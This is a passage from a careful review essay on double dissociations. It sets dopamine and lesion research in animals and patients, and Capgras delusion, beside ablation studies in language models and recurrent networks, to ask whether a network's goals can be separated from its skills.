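| Normal rat | Normal | Normal |
| Almost no dopamine | None | Normal |
| Almost no dopamine, taste paired with nausea | None | Replaced by disgust |
| Almost no dopamine, palatability drug | None | Increased |
| Damage to rear ventral pallidum | None | Replaced by disgust |
| Opioid drug in rear ventral pallidum | Increased | Increased |

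A single quantity can't easily explain the results in this table. Compared with a normal rat, a dopamine-depleted rat on the palatability drug wants food less but likes it more. A depleted rat with a taste aversion wants food less and likes it less. This pattern is the reversed association that Dunn and Kirsner looked for, although the comparison combines results from separate experiments. The evidence for separate parts comes mainly from the injections, because at sites where opioids increased liking, bicuculline could increase eating without affecting liking.

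### Do the faces show pleasure?

A critic could accept all these results and still deny that the rats felt anything. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, discusses two such critics. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux argues that an emotion is always a conscious feeling, and that the best evidence for one is what people say they feel. He thinks science can't determine whether animals feel anything when they react. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett argues that animals lack the concepts needed to construct human emotions such as anger.

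Berridge replies that nobody can be certain about another person's feelings either, so demanding certainty only for animals is a double standard. He also argues that emotional reactions can be unconscious in people. In one experiment, thirsty volunteers saw happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to notice them. Those shown happy faces poured and drank more of a fruit drink than those shown neutral ones, and those shown angry faces poured and drank less. Their reported mood did not change.

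This reply is a better defense of unconscious emotional reactions than of the idea that rats feel pleasure. If the faces show only an unconscious evaluation of the taste, we would have to stop using the word "pleasure", but the dissociation would remain, because dopamine depletion still spares the evaluation and abolishes the pursuit.

### Evidence from people

Some people's reports of what they enjoy match the results in rats. Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons, but Robinson and Berridge cite patients with the disease who gave normal ratings to sugar and to chocolate or vanilla milkshakes even when they were apathetic about rewards. In other studies, suppressing dopamine with drugs or diets reduced how much people said they wanted rewards, including drugs, but not how much they said they liked them.

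Cocaine users have shown wanting without any reported liking. In one experiment, they could press one button for cocaine and another for salt water. When the cocaine dose was too low for them to feel, they pressed the cocaine button more, even though they said that both buttons were worthless and that they were trying them equally often.

Some human evidence contradicts a simple rule that dopamine never affects enjoyment. Laura Ferreri and colleagues reported in 2019 that people enjoyed music more after taking levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and less after taking risperidone, which blocks dopamine receptors. Levodopa also raised the amount they would pay for the music, and risperidone lowered it. Risperidone also blocks serotonin receptors, but that can't explain the effect of levodopa.

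One possible explanation is that ratings of enjoyment partly measure wanting. Much of the pleasure of music comes from anticipating what happens next, and a person who is keen to hear more may rate the song more highly. Rømer Thomsen, Whybrow and Kringelbach (2015), in *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, describe a similar problem in psychiatry. Anhedonia, traditionally defined as an inability to feel pleasure, is a main symptom of depression, but the diagnostic criteria combine loss of interest with loss of pleasure. The paper reviews evidence that patients with depression or schizophrenia often have impaired wanting and learning, while some aspects of conscious liking are surprisingly intact. Some depressed patients may enjoy a reward when they receive it but give low ratings to past and future pleasures.

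Mood is also a poor measure of liking. Blum, Thanos and colleagues (2015), in *Dopamine in the Brain*, defend the older idea that a shortage of dopamine reduces satisfaction. They criticize a study in which levodopa did not improve the mood of healthy volunteers, arguing that it may have barely changed their dopamine levels. They may be right, but general mood wouldn't show whether someone enjoyed a particular reward anyway. They also cite the finding that depleting dopamine and noradrenaline does not lower the mood of healthy people, but that finding has the same problem.

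Robinson and Berridge say that the field has mostly accepted their view, though they quote prominent addiction researchers who still link reduced dopamine to reduced pleasure. Their account of the consensus deserves some caution because they are describing the success of their own theory. The rat experiments are stronger evidence than the human ones because they measured wanting and liking in different ways and removed almost all the dopamine.

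### Learning a maze without dopamine

Wanting and liking are both components of reward, and neither is the ability to obtain it. So even a perfect double dissociation between them wouldn't show that motivation is separate from skill. Learning is closer to skill, because learning where food is gives an animal part of what it needs to get it.

Researchers have tested this with mice that are genetically unable to make dopamine. Szczypka, Rainey and colleagues report in *Feeding behavior in dopamine-deficient mice* that these mice are normal at birth but gradually stop moving and eating, and die at three weeks. Daily injections of L-dopa (levodopa) keep them alive. Each injection makes them active for six to nine hours, during which they eat most of their daily food. Experimenters can therefore study the same mouse with and without dopamine, much as they can ablate part of an artificial network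 and then restore it.

Mice without dopamine barely move, so they can't show whether they have learned anything. In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards*, Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues (2005) solved this problem by giving the mice caffeine, which gets them moving and eating without restoring dopamine. The lead author, Siobhan Robinson, is a different person from Berridge's co-author Terry Robinson.

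The experiment used a T-maze, in which a mouse runs down a corridor and turns into one of two arms. Only one arm contained food. It went as follows:

1. The researchers first confirmed that the mice did about as well as normal mice in the maze when they had L-dopa.
2. They then trained mice on caffeine, without dopamine. These mice chose an arm at random. When they happened to enter the correct one, they ate all the food, but they took about three times as long to approach it as mice on L-dopa.
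3. Finally, they gave L-dopa to the mice that had trained on caffeine. On the first day with dopamine, these mice preferred the correct arm.

Without dopamine, the mice had learned where the food was but had not used that knowledge. Anyone who tested them only on caffeine would have concluded that they had learned nothing. The commentary *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005) concluded that dopamine is necessary for wanting, but not for liking or normal reward learning.

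Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing competence without motivation. The mice's competence also resembles capability as Shah and colleagues define it, except that the mice needed a drug rather than a little more training.

The result has not held in every task. Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006), in *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, taught ten dopamine-deficient mice to press levers for food while they were on L-dopa. At first both levers worked, then only one did, and lights blinked above it. Over twelve daily sessions, the five mice that stayed on L-dopa learned to prefer the working lever, while the five given caffeine did not.

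All ten mice then received L-dopa for another twelve days. If the caffeine group had already learned which lever worked without showing it, they should have preferred that lever immediately. Instead, they learned gradually, though somewhat faster than the first group, so they might have learned something without dopamine, but not the whole task.

The mice on caffeine may have failed to learn because they lacked motivation. Mice on L-dopa pressed the lever and went straight to the food pellet, usually within five seconds. Mice on caffeine wandered around the cage first and seemed to find the pellet by accident, perhaps too late to connect it with the lever. So motivation and competence could be separate in a trained animal even if the animal needs motivation to become competent.

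Caffeine is also an imperfect control. It blocks receptors that are common on some of the neurons in the striatum that respond to dopamine, so it may partly replace dopamine's effect there, though it is unlikely to reproduce the brief bursts of dopamine that normally accompany rewards and the cues that predict them. The T-maze experiment therefore shows that mice can learn a place without dopamine, but not that they can learn it without any activity in the circuits that dopamine normally influences.

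The reverse case is an animal that is motivated but can't learn. H.M. was roughly like this when he kept asking the night nurse where he was. But nobody gave H.M. and the mice the same test, so the two cases together only suggest a double dissociation.

### Less motivation with the same skill

Removing all of an animal's dopamine makes it hard to separate effects on motivation from effects on movement, but smaller lesions avoid this problem. *What can rodent models tell us about apathy and associated neuropsychiatric symptoms* (Magnard, Vachez and colleagues, 2016) reviews experiments in which researchers injected 6-OHDA into the substantia nigra of rats, where many dopamine neurons begin. The rats lost up to 80% of the dopamine fibres in the dorsal striatum but less than 20% of those in the nucleus accumbens.

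These rats did worse in a runway with tasty food at the end, and pressed a lever less often for sugar water. But they could still balance on a rotating rod, walk normally and press the lever in quick succession. They also preferred sugar water to plain water when both were freely available. The lesion made the rats less willing to work for a reward, but they could still make the movements needed to get it.

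The evidence that the animals valued sugar normally is weaker. In some studies, rats with this kind of lesion had a normal preference for a 2% sugar solution but a reduced preference for 0.5% or 0.8% solutions. The evidence that the animals moved normally is better, because the researchers measured movement in several ways.

Later experiments have made the division more precise. *Implication of dorsostriatal D3 receptors in motivational processes* found that rats injected in the dorsal striatum with a drug that blocks D3 dopamine receptors could still start working for sugar but gave up sooner. They still drank the sugar water and preferred it to plain water. In *Medial nucleus accumbens dopamine receptors modulate motivation for wheel running*, Nishitani, Kokume and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to a reward other than food. They made mice work for access to a running wheel, so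 they could measure this effort separately from how long the mice ran.

These experiments concern how strongly an animal is motivated, whereas the CoinRun experiment concerned which goal the agent pursued. *Putting desire on a budget* summarizes John Salamone's finding that changing dopamine alters how much effort animals will make for a preferred food, but not which food they prefer when they can eat freely. A rat with less dopamine may therefore settle for worse food that is easier to get, even though its preferences have not changed. On this view, reducing dopamine is more like making every reward harder to get than like giving the animal a new goal.

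Addiction may be closer to a change of goal. In Robinson and Berridge's theory, repeated drug use makes some people's dopamine systems react more strongly for months or years. Because this reaction becomes attached to drugs and the cues that predict them, people can want drugs increasingly without liking them more. Their ability to plan and act could remain intact while they pursue something different. But this change comes from learning as well as altered brain chemistry, so we can't use it to identify a part of the brain that contains the goal.

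### When rats stop caring what a lever produces

Reward devaluation tests more directly whether behaviour depends on a particular outcome. A rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less valuable, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness. Finally, the rat gets the lever back, but pressing it no longer delivers food, so the rat can't learn during the test that the food has become unappealing.

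If the rat presses less, its behaviour depends on what outcome it expects and how much it currently values that outcome. Psychologists call this goal-directed behaviour. If the rat keeps pressing at the same rate, the pressing is a habit. Normal rats usually press less if they have had a little training but keep pressing if they have had a lot.

Simon Killcross and Etienne Coutureau reported in 2003 that lesions to two neighbouring areas of the rat's frontal cortex had opposite effects. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area kept pressing for devalued food even after little training. Rats with damage to the infralimbic area pressed less for devalued food even after a lot of training, when normal rats had formed a habit. Henry Yin and colleagues found a similar contrast in the dorsal striatum, where lesions to the inner part made rats insensitive to devaluation and lesions to the outer part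 stopped habits from taking over. *Striatal Circuits as a Common Node for Autism Pathophysiology* also describes the inner part as supporting goal-directed behaviour and the outer part as supporting automatic behaviour.

A rat with a prelimbic lesion resembles an agent that keeps its skill but no longer adjusts it to its goal. The rat still presses the lever for food that it would not eat. The CoinRun agent would behave much the same way if it had only habits.

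These lesions form a double dissociation between two ways of controlling an action, not between goals and competence. The infralimbic lesion makes lever pressing depend more on the outcome, without making the rat worse at pressing. In the table for goals and competence, the prelimbic lesion would partly fit the first row, because it spares the skill and removes the influence of the goal. Neither lesion fits the second row. Lever pressing is also so easy that it might survive damage that would ruin a more demanding skill.

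### Apathy and apraxia

Some neurological patients seem to show both halves of a double dissociation. Apathy is a lack of motivation, with marked difficulty starting and continuing voluntary activities. Magnard and colleagues report that estimates of its prevalence in Parkinson's disease range from 17% to 70%, depending on the patients and the rating scale. In one study, apathetic patients recognized how valuable a reward was, but the prospect of getting it did not lead them to make an effort.

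The most striking form is auto-activation deficit, which can follow damage to both sides of the basal ganglia, a group of deep brain structures that includes the striatum. Patients keep many of their abilities but rarely use them unprompted. They may sit for hours without doing or apparently thinking anything, yet they can often do a task well when somebody asks them to.

Patients with apraxia have roughly the opposite problem. They can't carry out skilled movements properly, although they are not paralysed and understand what they are supposed to do. A patient who wants to brush her teeth might hold the toothbrush the wrong way or make the wrong movement with it. The usual cause is damage to the left side of the brain, often in the parietal lobe.

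Together, apathy and apraxia look like a double dissociation between motivation and skill, but clinicians diagnose them with different tests. They test for apraxia by asking patients to copy gestures or show how they would use a tool, and they assess apathy with interviews and rating scales about everyday life. To compare the two conditions properly, researchers would have to measure spontaneous effort and skill on the same activities in both groups.

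Apraxia can also depend on the situation. Some patients can't show a doctor how to wave goodbye but wave normally when they leave the room. They have not entirely lost the skill, so part of their problem may be turning an instruction into the right movement.

Auto-activation deficit doesn't separate a person's goals from their skills either. Patients can pursue a goal when a doctor gives them one, but they have lost the tendency to start pursuing goals without help. They mostly pursue fewer outcomes, whereas a lesion to the CoinRun agent's goal component should make it pursue a different outcome just as skilfully.

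## What do Capgras delusion and face blindness show?

Some brain disorders redirect people's behaviour instead of reducing it. People with Capgras delusion believe that an identical-looking impostor has replaced someone they know, usually a partner or close relative. Ellis and Lewis (2001), in *Capgras delusion*, describe a British teacher who developed it after a car crash. He insisted that his wife had died in the crash and that the woman living with him was an impostor. He felt uncomfortable with her, and successfully sued the other driver for the distress.

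Capgras delusion is named after Joseph Capgras, who and Jean Reboul-Lachaux described a patient called Mme M. in 1923. She believed that doubles had replaced her husband, children and neighbours, and that new doubles kept replacing the old ones, 80 times in her husband's case. Most patients have a psychiatric illness such as paranoid schizophrenia, but the delusion can also follow a brain injury. Some patients are so convinced that they are prepared to kill the supposed impostor.

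Patients with Capgras delusion usually agree that the supposed impostor looks exactly like the person they believe has been replaced. To explain how someone can recognize a face and still deny whose it is, psychologists turned to face blindness, a disorder in which people can't recognize faces.

### Recognition without awareness

People with prosopagnosia, or face blindness, can't recognize the faces of people they know but can recognize their voices. The condition usually follows damage to the lower part of the right temporal lobe. Some patients still react to familiar faces without knowing it, which psychologists call covert recognition.

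The usual test measures skin conductance. An experimenter attaches electrodes to two fingers and applies a small voltage. Arousal pushes sweat up the ducts in the skin, so the skin conducts electricity better even when no sweat is visible. Conductance peaks between one and five seconds after a face appears, and the peak is considerably larger for a familiar face.

Bauer used this method in *Autonomic recognition of names and faces in prosopagnosia* (1984). His patient could not identify any of the celebrities or relatives from their faces, and did no better than chance when choosing from five names for each face. But his skin responses distinguished the correct names from incorrect ones far more accurately. *Non-conscious face recognition in patients with face agnosia* (1988) reports four more patients, all with larger and more frequent skin responses to familiar faces than to unfamiliar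 ones.

### Mirror images

In 1990, Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that Capgras delusion is the mirror image of prosopagnosia, or face blindness, in which people can't consciously recognize faces but sometimes still respond to them emotionally. They suggested that people with Capgras delusion recognize faces but lack the emotional response. On their account, a man with the delusion sees a face that looks exactly like his wife's but doesn't have his usual reaction to it, and he explains the conflict by deciding that she is somebody else.

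This theory predicts that people with Capgras delusion will not have a stronger skin response to familiar faces than to strangers' faces. In *Reduced autonomic responses to faces in Capgras delusion*, Ellis, Young and colleagues (1997) tested five people with the delusion, five other psychiatric patients and five healthy people. Both comparison groups responded more strongly to familiar faces, but the people with Capgras delusion did not.

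The people with Capgras delusion had weak skin responses overall, so the researchers adjusted the scores for each person's range. They also played a loud tone repeatedly, and the patients responded to it as healthy people did. A general loss of arousal therefore can't easily explain the result, though each group had only five people.

Hirstein and Ramachandran (1997), in *Capgras syndrome*, studied D.S., a man who came to believe after a car accident that his parents were impostors. He believed this when he saw them but not when he spoke to them on the telephone. His skin responses to familiar and unfamiliar faces did not differ. Lewis, Sherwood and colleagues, in *Autonomic responses to familiar faces without autonomic responses to familiar voices*, describe the reverse case, a patient with a delusion about voices who had autonomic responses to familiar faces but not to familiar voices.

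The theory has more trouble explaining which people the patients take for impostors. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggest that we expect to feel warmth when we see a parent or spouse but not when we see the mailman, so only close relatives seem wrong without it. But *Nature and extent of person recognition impairments associated with Capgras syndrome* points out that healthy people also have stronger skin responses to famous faces. A missing response to loved ones also can't explain delusions about strangers. *Cognitive neuropsychiatric analysis of an additional large Capgras delusion case series* (2019) describes 34 patients in London, seven of whom misidentified somebody other than a relative or partner. Four of those seven didn't misidentify any relative or partner.

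### One route or two?

Bauer thought the brain recognizes faces by two independent routes, a lower one that identifies the person and an upper one that detects the face's emotional significance. Nora Breen and her colleagues replied that the upper route mainly guides actions and is unlikely to recognize faces. In their model, a single route recognizes the face and then splits into two branches. One retrieves the person's identity and the other produces an emotional response.

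Prosopagnosia alone would not require even this division. Ellis and Lewis point out that a damaged artificial network with a single route can fail to identify a face but still be influenced by it. Enough of the signal may get through to make the person's name easier to recognize, for example, but not enough to retrieve facts about the person. Partial damage to the ordinary route could therefore produce this kind of covert recognition.

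If the emotional response to a face needed less signal than conscious recognition, it should not fail first. This explanation therefore has more trouble with patients who identify faces normally but have no emotional response to them, just as K.F. was harder to explain than H.M. The evidence supports a division somewhere after visual information about the face reaches the brain, but both branches may still share most of the machinery for recognizing faces.

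A person can also show one of the two kinds of covert recognition without the other. Ellis, Lewis and colleagues studied a person with Capgras delusion whose behaviour showed covert recognition but whose skin response was missing (*Automatic without autonomic responses to familiar faces*). An experimenter who had measured only one of these might have drawn the wrong conclusion about what the damage had spared.

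### Why a missing response is not enough

Some people lose the emotional response to familiar faces without developing Capgras delusion, which complicates Ellis and Young's theory. In *Double Dissociation between Overt and Covert Face Recognition* (1995), Tranel, Damasio and Damasio reported on four patients with damage to both sides of the ventromedial frontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. The patients identified familiar faces normally, but their skin responses were no stronger to these faces than to unfamiliar ones. Later theorists emphasized that these patients did not have Capgras delusion.

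| | Identifies familiar faces | Stronger skin response to familiar faces | Believes in impostors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Some people with prosopagnosia | No | Yes | No |
| Ventromedial frontal patients | Yes | No | No |
| People with Capgras delusion | Yes | No | Yes |

The last two rows differ only in the delusion, so the missing response alone can't explain it. Max Coltheart and Martin Davies defend a two-factor theory in *What is Capgras delusion* (2022). In their account, the missing response prompts the idea that a stranger has replaced a familiar person, and the idea becomes a belief only if the patient's ability to evaluate hypotheses is also impaired.

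Bayes' theorem shows why most people would reject the idea. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the missing response is 1,000 times more probable if the woman is a stranger than if she is the man's wife. If the odds against a perfect double were 10 million to one beforehand, they are still 10,000 to one afterwards. A man who weighed the evidence normally would conclude that something was wrong with him, especially if the woman knew everything only his wife could know.

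One-factor theorists deny that the delusion requires this additional impairment. The psychologist Brendan Maher argued that delusions are roughly normal responses to very abnormal experiences. Skin conductance measures arousal rather than the experience of seeing a face, so patients with the same readings could have had different experiences. The ventromedial patients might have felt that they were looking at someone familiar, while the people with Capgras delusion did not.

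The philosopher Philip Gerrans locates the problem in perception. According to Gerrans, the brain has a system that matches a face to the individual it belongs to, and in Capgras delusion this system fails to match a familiar face to the right person. The mismatch is almost perceptual, and reasoning can't correct it. On this account, the patient doesn't start with a missing feeling and then invent an impostor to explain it, because the woman already looks like somebody else who resembles his wife. Garry Young, in *Amending the revisionist model*, describes the choice between these accounts as whether the delusion explains an odd experience or endorses what the experience seems to show. (He is a different person from Ellis's co-author.)

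An abnormal experience might explain where the idea comes from, but a one-factor theory must also explain why patients keep believing it when relatives and doctors give them good reasons not to. The two-factor theory explains this better, but "impaired hypothesis evaluation" can become a label for whatever the ventromedial patients lack unless researchers can measure it separately. If the impairment were general, we would expect patients to have other delusions too. Most patients in the London series did, though many had psychiatric illnesses that could have caused several delusions at once.

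### Looking for the two factors in the brain

The lesions that cause these delusions have no single location in common, so brain scans may not reveal the impairments directly. *Finding the imposter* (Oxford University Press, 2016) reports that most of the lesions were on the right side of the brain. This pattern did not appear among the psychiatric patients in the London series.

Darby and colleagues therefore looked at what the damaged areas were connected to, in a paper also called *Finding the imposter* (2017). They collected 17 cases in which a lesion had caused Capgras delusion or a similar misidentification. They then used brain scans of healthy people to find regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the site of each lesion, a method called lesion network mapping.

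All 17 lesion sites were connected to the left retrosplenial cortex, a region near the back of the brain that is active when people see familiar things. Sixteen were also connected to a right frontal region that is active when something violates people's expectations, which Darby and colleagues regard as part of evaluating beliefs. Another 15 lesions, which had caused other kinds of delusion, were connected to regions for violated expectations but not to those for familiarity. The two-factor theory would predict this pattern, which would also explain how one lesion can cause both impairments.

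van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, argue that the method produces much the same map for almost any disorder. They reduce it to a sum:

map = m₁C + m₂C + … + mₙC

C is a table of the connections between every pair of regions in healthy brains, and each m marks the regions that one patient's lesion covers. The method adds up the rows of C that the lesions select. If the lesions are in many different places, the total approaches the sum of all the rows, which shows only how strongly each region is connected to the rest of the brain. A region with strong connections everywhere will appear on the map whatever symptoms the patients had.

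Maps from sets of 20 to 25 scattered lesions correlated with this general pattern at more than 0.62, and the map from Darby's 17 lesions correlated with it at 0.65. Van den Heuvel and colleagues examined 102 published maps and found a significant trace of the pattern in 78. Randomly placed lesions often gave results similar to those from real ones.

Defenders of the method say they test whether a map is specific to a symptom. In *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* (Askham, 2026), Shan Siddiqi says that he and Michael Fox, one of the method's developers, reanalysed their data and the results held up. Van den Heuvel replies that more tests can't fix a method that draws every map from the same table of connections. His co-author Luca Cocchi calls the method "probably not salvageable" in The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

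It is better to compare the real lesions with the same lesions moved to random places. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) did this 10,000 times for each set in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, preserving the lesions' size, shape and overlap. The real lesions still pointed to particular regions for visual deficits, amnesia and stuttering, but not for migraine. In contrast, van den Heuvel and colleagues found that 70 of 78 maps failed a test against random lesions.

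Cui's preprint suggests that the method can detect specific networks, but the preprint did not include Capgras delusion. Darby's comparison with other delusions is more informative than the 17 lesions alone, because general wiring should affect both groups. The map is still weak evidence for where the two factors are until somebody repeats the analysis with better controls. The case for two factors depends mainly on the ventromedial patients, and the skin-conductance experiments did not use this method.

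### Has the goal changed?

The mirror-image proposal separates identifying a person from responding emotionally to them, which is different from separating skill from motivation. An emotional response is not the same as wanting or liking. Somebody with prosopagnosia may want to find a friend in a crowd and be unable to pick out the right face, but nobody tested whether people with Capgras delusion had lost a corresponding motivation while keeping the skill.

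A person with Capgras delusion may behave differently without having different goals. The teacher avoided the woman he lived with, but he was distressed that his wife had died. He may have cared about his wife as much as before and been wrong about who she was. Likewise, if an ablation made a coin-seeking CoinRun agent ignore coins, the agent might have lost its ability to identify them rather than its tendency to pursue them. Its choice of destination would change in either case, so choice alone is an imperfect measure of the goal.

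The delusion also shows that damage can produce a new, organized error rather than a gap in belief. The teacher acquired a specific belief about his wife that remained stable and guided what he did. Ellis and Lewis note that cases caused by brain damage make it hard to defend older psychodynamic theories, which explained such delusions by hidden feelings about the relative. We have no reason to think the teacher secretly suspected his wife before the crash.

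An ablated network can make an organized error for a much simpler reason. Suppose a CoinRun agent moves right if g − 2 is greater than zero and left otherwise, where g is the activation of one unit. During training, g is always about 5, so the agent goes right. If an experimenter sets g to zero, g − 2 becomes −2, and the agent runs left in every level.

This differs from the Sprague effect, in which a second lesion restored a response the cats had lost after the first. The agent had never gone left before the ablation, and the constant of −2 had no visible effect while g was large. Someone watching the ablated agent might think the experimenter had uncovered a hidden goal of reaching the left-hand end, when the ablation had created the behaviour.

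## Which abilities have been dissociated in trained networks?

Before looking for a goal component in a network, we can ask how well ablation separates one ability from another. Some networks develop specialized parts without being designed to. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) mentions two well-known cases. In 2019, Yang and colleagues trained small networks on many tasks and found groups of units that were each active in only one task. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues found that image-recognition networks trained on both faces and objects had developed a separate part for each.

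Han and colleagues looked for a similar division in large language models, networks trained to predict the next word or word fragment in a text.

### Language and three kinds of reasoning

The researchers assembled 46 tasks in four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different network of human brain regions. Eight tasks tested language, such as matching a verb to its subject. Twenty tested formal reasoning in arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine tested physical reasoning, such as judging whether an object will float, and nine tested social reasoning, such as inferring how somebody feels after losing a competition. The six language models had 24 to 123 billion parameters (adjustable numbers).

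Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =". Han and colleagues wanted to know which neurons (here, hidden units) made a model give one answer and not the other. They could have copied each neuron's activation from one question into the other and watched the answer, which is called activation patching. But each model has more than a million of these neurons, so they used a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every neuron at once:

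score of neuron i = (zᵢ − zᵢ′) × gᵢ

Here zᵢ is the neuron's activation on the original question, zᵢ′ is its activation on the alternative, and gᵢ is how much the model's preference for the original answer grows per unit of extra activation. If a neuron's activation is 3 on one question and 1 on the other, and each unit adds 0.2 to the preference, the neuron scores 0.4. The estimate assumes the effect is proportional to the change in activation, which is only approximately true.

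For each task, the researchers selected the top 0.1% of neurons, or 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model. Two tasks from the same domain shared an average of 12.9% of their combined neurons, compared with 3.0% for two tasks from different domains.

They then ablated the selected neurons to check that the models depended on them. They always used one task to choose the neurons and another to measure the damage, because neurons chosen for their effect on addition would be expected to affect addition. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from different domains.

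| Domain | Drop on other tasks in the domain | Drop on tasks in other domains | Drop in this domain after ablating other domains' neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% | 1.9% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% | 3.7% |

The clearest double dissociation is between language and reasoning. Ablating language neurons impaired language and had little effect on anything else, while ablating reasoning neurons impaired reasoning and had little effect on language. The evidence for a separate social component is much weaker, because the differences in the last row were not statistically significant.

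Formal reasoning also has a large influence on the overall average because its many tasks supply 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs. If each domain counted equally, the average drop within a domain would be about 19%.

Han and colleagues also illustrate the damage by asking one model how a rubber band changes after several days in a hot car. The model got the physics right but made grammatical mistakes when they ablated its language neurons. When they ablated its physical-reasoning neurons instead, it wrote grammatical sentences that were wrong about the rubber band. This is only one question, and they ablated 5% of the neurons to make the effect visible.

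### How complete is the separation?

The size of these effects depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Han and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with the value it would have had on the alternative question. If the model is working out 86 + 15, for example, it receives part of the signal for 86 + 16. The ablation therefore removes the neuron's contribution and also pushes the model towards a particular wrong answer, which violates the assumption that damage only removes function.

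In one of the models, the researchers compared this method with two others, which replaced the activations with their average or with zero. The drop in formal reasoning was 32.9% with the original method, 8.0% with averages and 6.2% with zeros. Both alternatives were still selective, with drops of under 1% in other domains. But the model kept most of its ability to reason, whereas H.M.'s loss was almost total.

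Ablating more neurons does more damage, but the damage is also less selective. The same model gave these results with the original method:

| Share of neurons ablated | Drop within the domain | Drop in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 15.0% | 1.2% |
| 0.1% | 18.3% | 2.0% |
| 1% | 29.0% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 43.0% | 16.6% |

The idea of increasing the damage comes from Glymour's shape-naming example. With more damage, the dissociation persists but becomes less clear. The lower-ranked neurons may be shared by several domains, or the ranking may be less accurate for neurons with small effects. Either way, the results fit a small set of specialized neurons working with many shared ones better than they fit four self-contained modules.

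A more basic worry is that tasks in the same domain share vocabulary. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials, so a model might use the same neurons for two physical tasks just because both are about objects. To test this, Han and colleagues selected neurons in the same way in GPT-2, an older model with only 124 million parameters. GPT-2 got both questions in a pair right 77% of the time on language tasks. On the three kinds of reasoning, it got both right 3% to 9% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it usually preferred the same answer to both questions.

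In GPT-2, neuron overlap separated language from everything else but did not clearly separate the three kinds of reasoning, which suggests that the finer division depends on being able to do the tasks. GPT-2 is a limited control, though, because it is so much smaller that it may also represent word meanings less well. The researchers also measured only overlap in GPT-2 and did not ablate anything.

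A direct comparison with the wording of the questions gives better evidence that the groups don't just reflect similar wording. Han and colleagues grouped the tasks by shared neurons, and these groups matched the four domains with a score of 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping the tasks by the similarity of their words or sentences scored 0.39 at best.

Seven of the nine physical tasks use the same template of two solved examples followed by a new case, so some of the neurons these tasks share might still respond to the template rather than to physics.

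### Functions that share the same units

Two functions can be separate even if every unit takes part in both. *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (Saha, Bergen and Khosla, 2026) argues that researchers often miss this because they look for specialized units.

Suppose task A needs a quantity a, task B needs a quantity b, and a network stores both in two units with these activations:

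h₁ = a + b

h₂ = a − b

Ablating either unit harms both tasks. But half the sum of the two activations is a, and half their difference is b. An experimenter can calculate a and b, set a to zero, and convert back to activations, which leaves h₁ = b and h₂ = −b. Task A then fails, but task B still works.

Saha and colleagues distinguish three levels at which functions may separate:

- **Units:** each function has its own set of units.
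- **Rotated subspaces:** each function has its own directions in the network's activity, and the directions for one function are at right angles to those for the other. The example above is of this kind.
- **General linear subspaces:** each function has its own directions, but they need not be at right angles. If h₁ = a + b and h₂ = b, no rotation separates a from b, but subtracting h₂ from h₁ gives a.

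Anything that separates at one level also separates at the levels below it in the list. To find the subspaces, Saha and colleagues train a matrix Q that converts the network's activity h into three blocks:

Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_rest]

Training adjusts Q until a simple readout can get the answer to task A from z_A and to task B from z_B. The third block holds whatever is left. The researchers then run the network again, setting z_A or z_B to zero at every time step and converting the result back into ordinary activations, and measure accuracy on both tasks.

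They summarize the results with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

Each s is the drop in accuracy on the task that an ablation is supposed to harm, and each c is the drop on the task it is supposed to spare. The index is the smaller s minus the larger c, so a strong dissociation in one direction can't make up for a missing one in the other.

Ten networks that judged either motion or colour show how this works. Each network received noisy information about both, along with a signal for which one to report. The average accuracies were:

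| Ablation | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Motion subspace | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Colour subspace | 84.6% | 55.8% |

The intended drops are 36.4 and 31.4 percentage points, and the side effects are 3.6 and 2.6. The index is therefore 0.314 − 0.036, or about 0.28. Guessing gets half the answers right, so an ablation that reduced the networks to guessing with no side effects would score only about 0.37. The general linear subspaces produced the 0.28 index, while separating the units into groups or rotating the activity gave an index close to zero.

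### Networks that seemed to have no modules

Saha and colleagues' main test used recurrent networks, in which units feed back into one another over time. Following Yang and colleagues, they trained networks of 256 units on 11 tasks. Some networks calculated each unit's activation with the softplus function, whose output is always positive, while others used tanh, whose output is between −1 and 1.

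Yang and colleagues had found that tanh networks lack the clear groups of specialized units that softplus networks have. Saha and colleagues found the same with two unrelated tasks. In one, the network has to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and in the other it has to report the stronger of two stimuli. About 74% of the softplus units varied much more during one task than during the other, compared with 30% of the tanh units. Ablation gave the following indices:

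| Network | Units | Rotated subspaces | General linear subspaces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |

The tanh network contains a double dissociation, but ablating the units that look specialized would not reveal it. A search for better groupings of its units raised the index only to 0.08. If an agent's goal and skill shared units in this way, ablating one group of units at a time could wrongly suggest that the goal and skill were inseparable.

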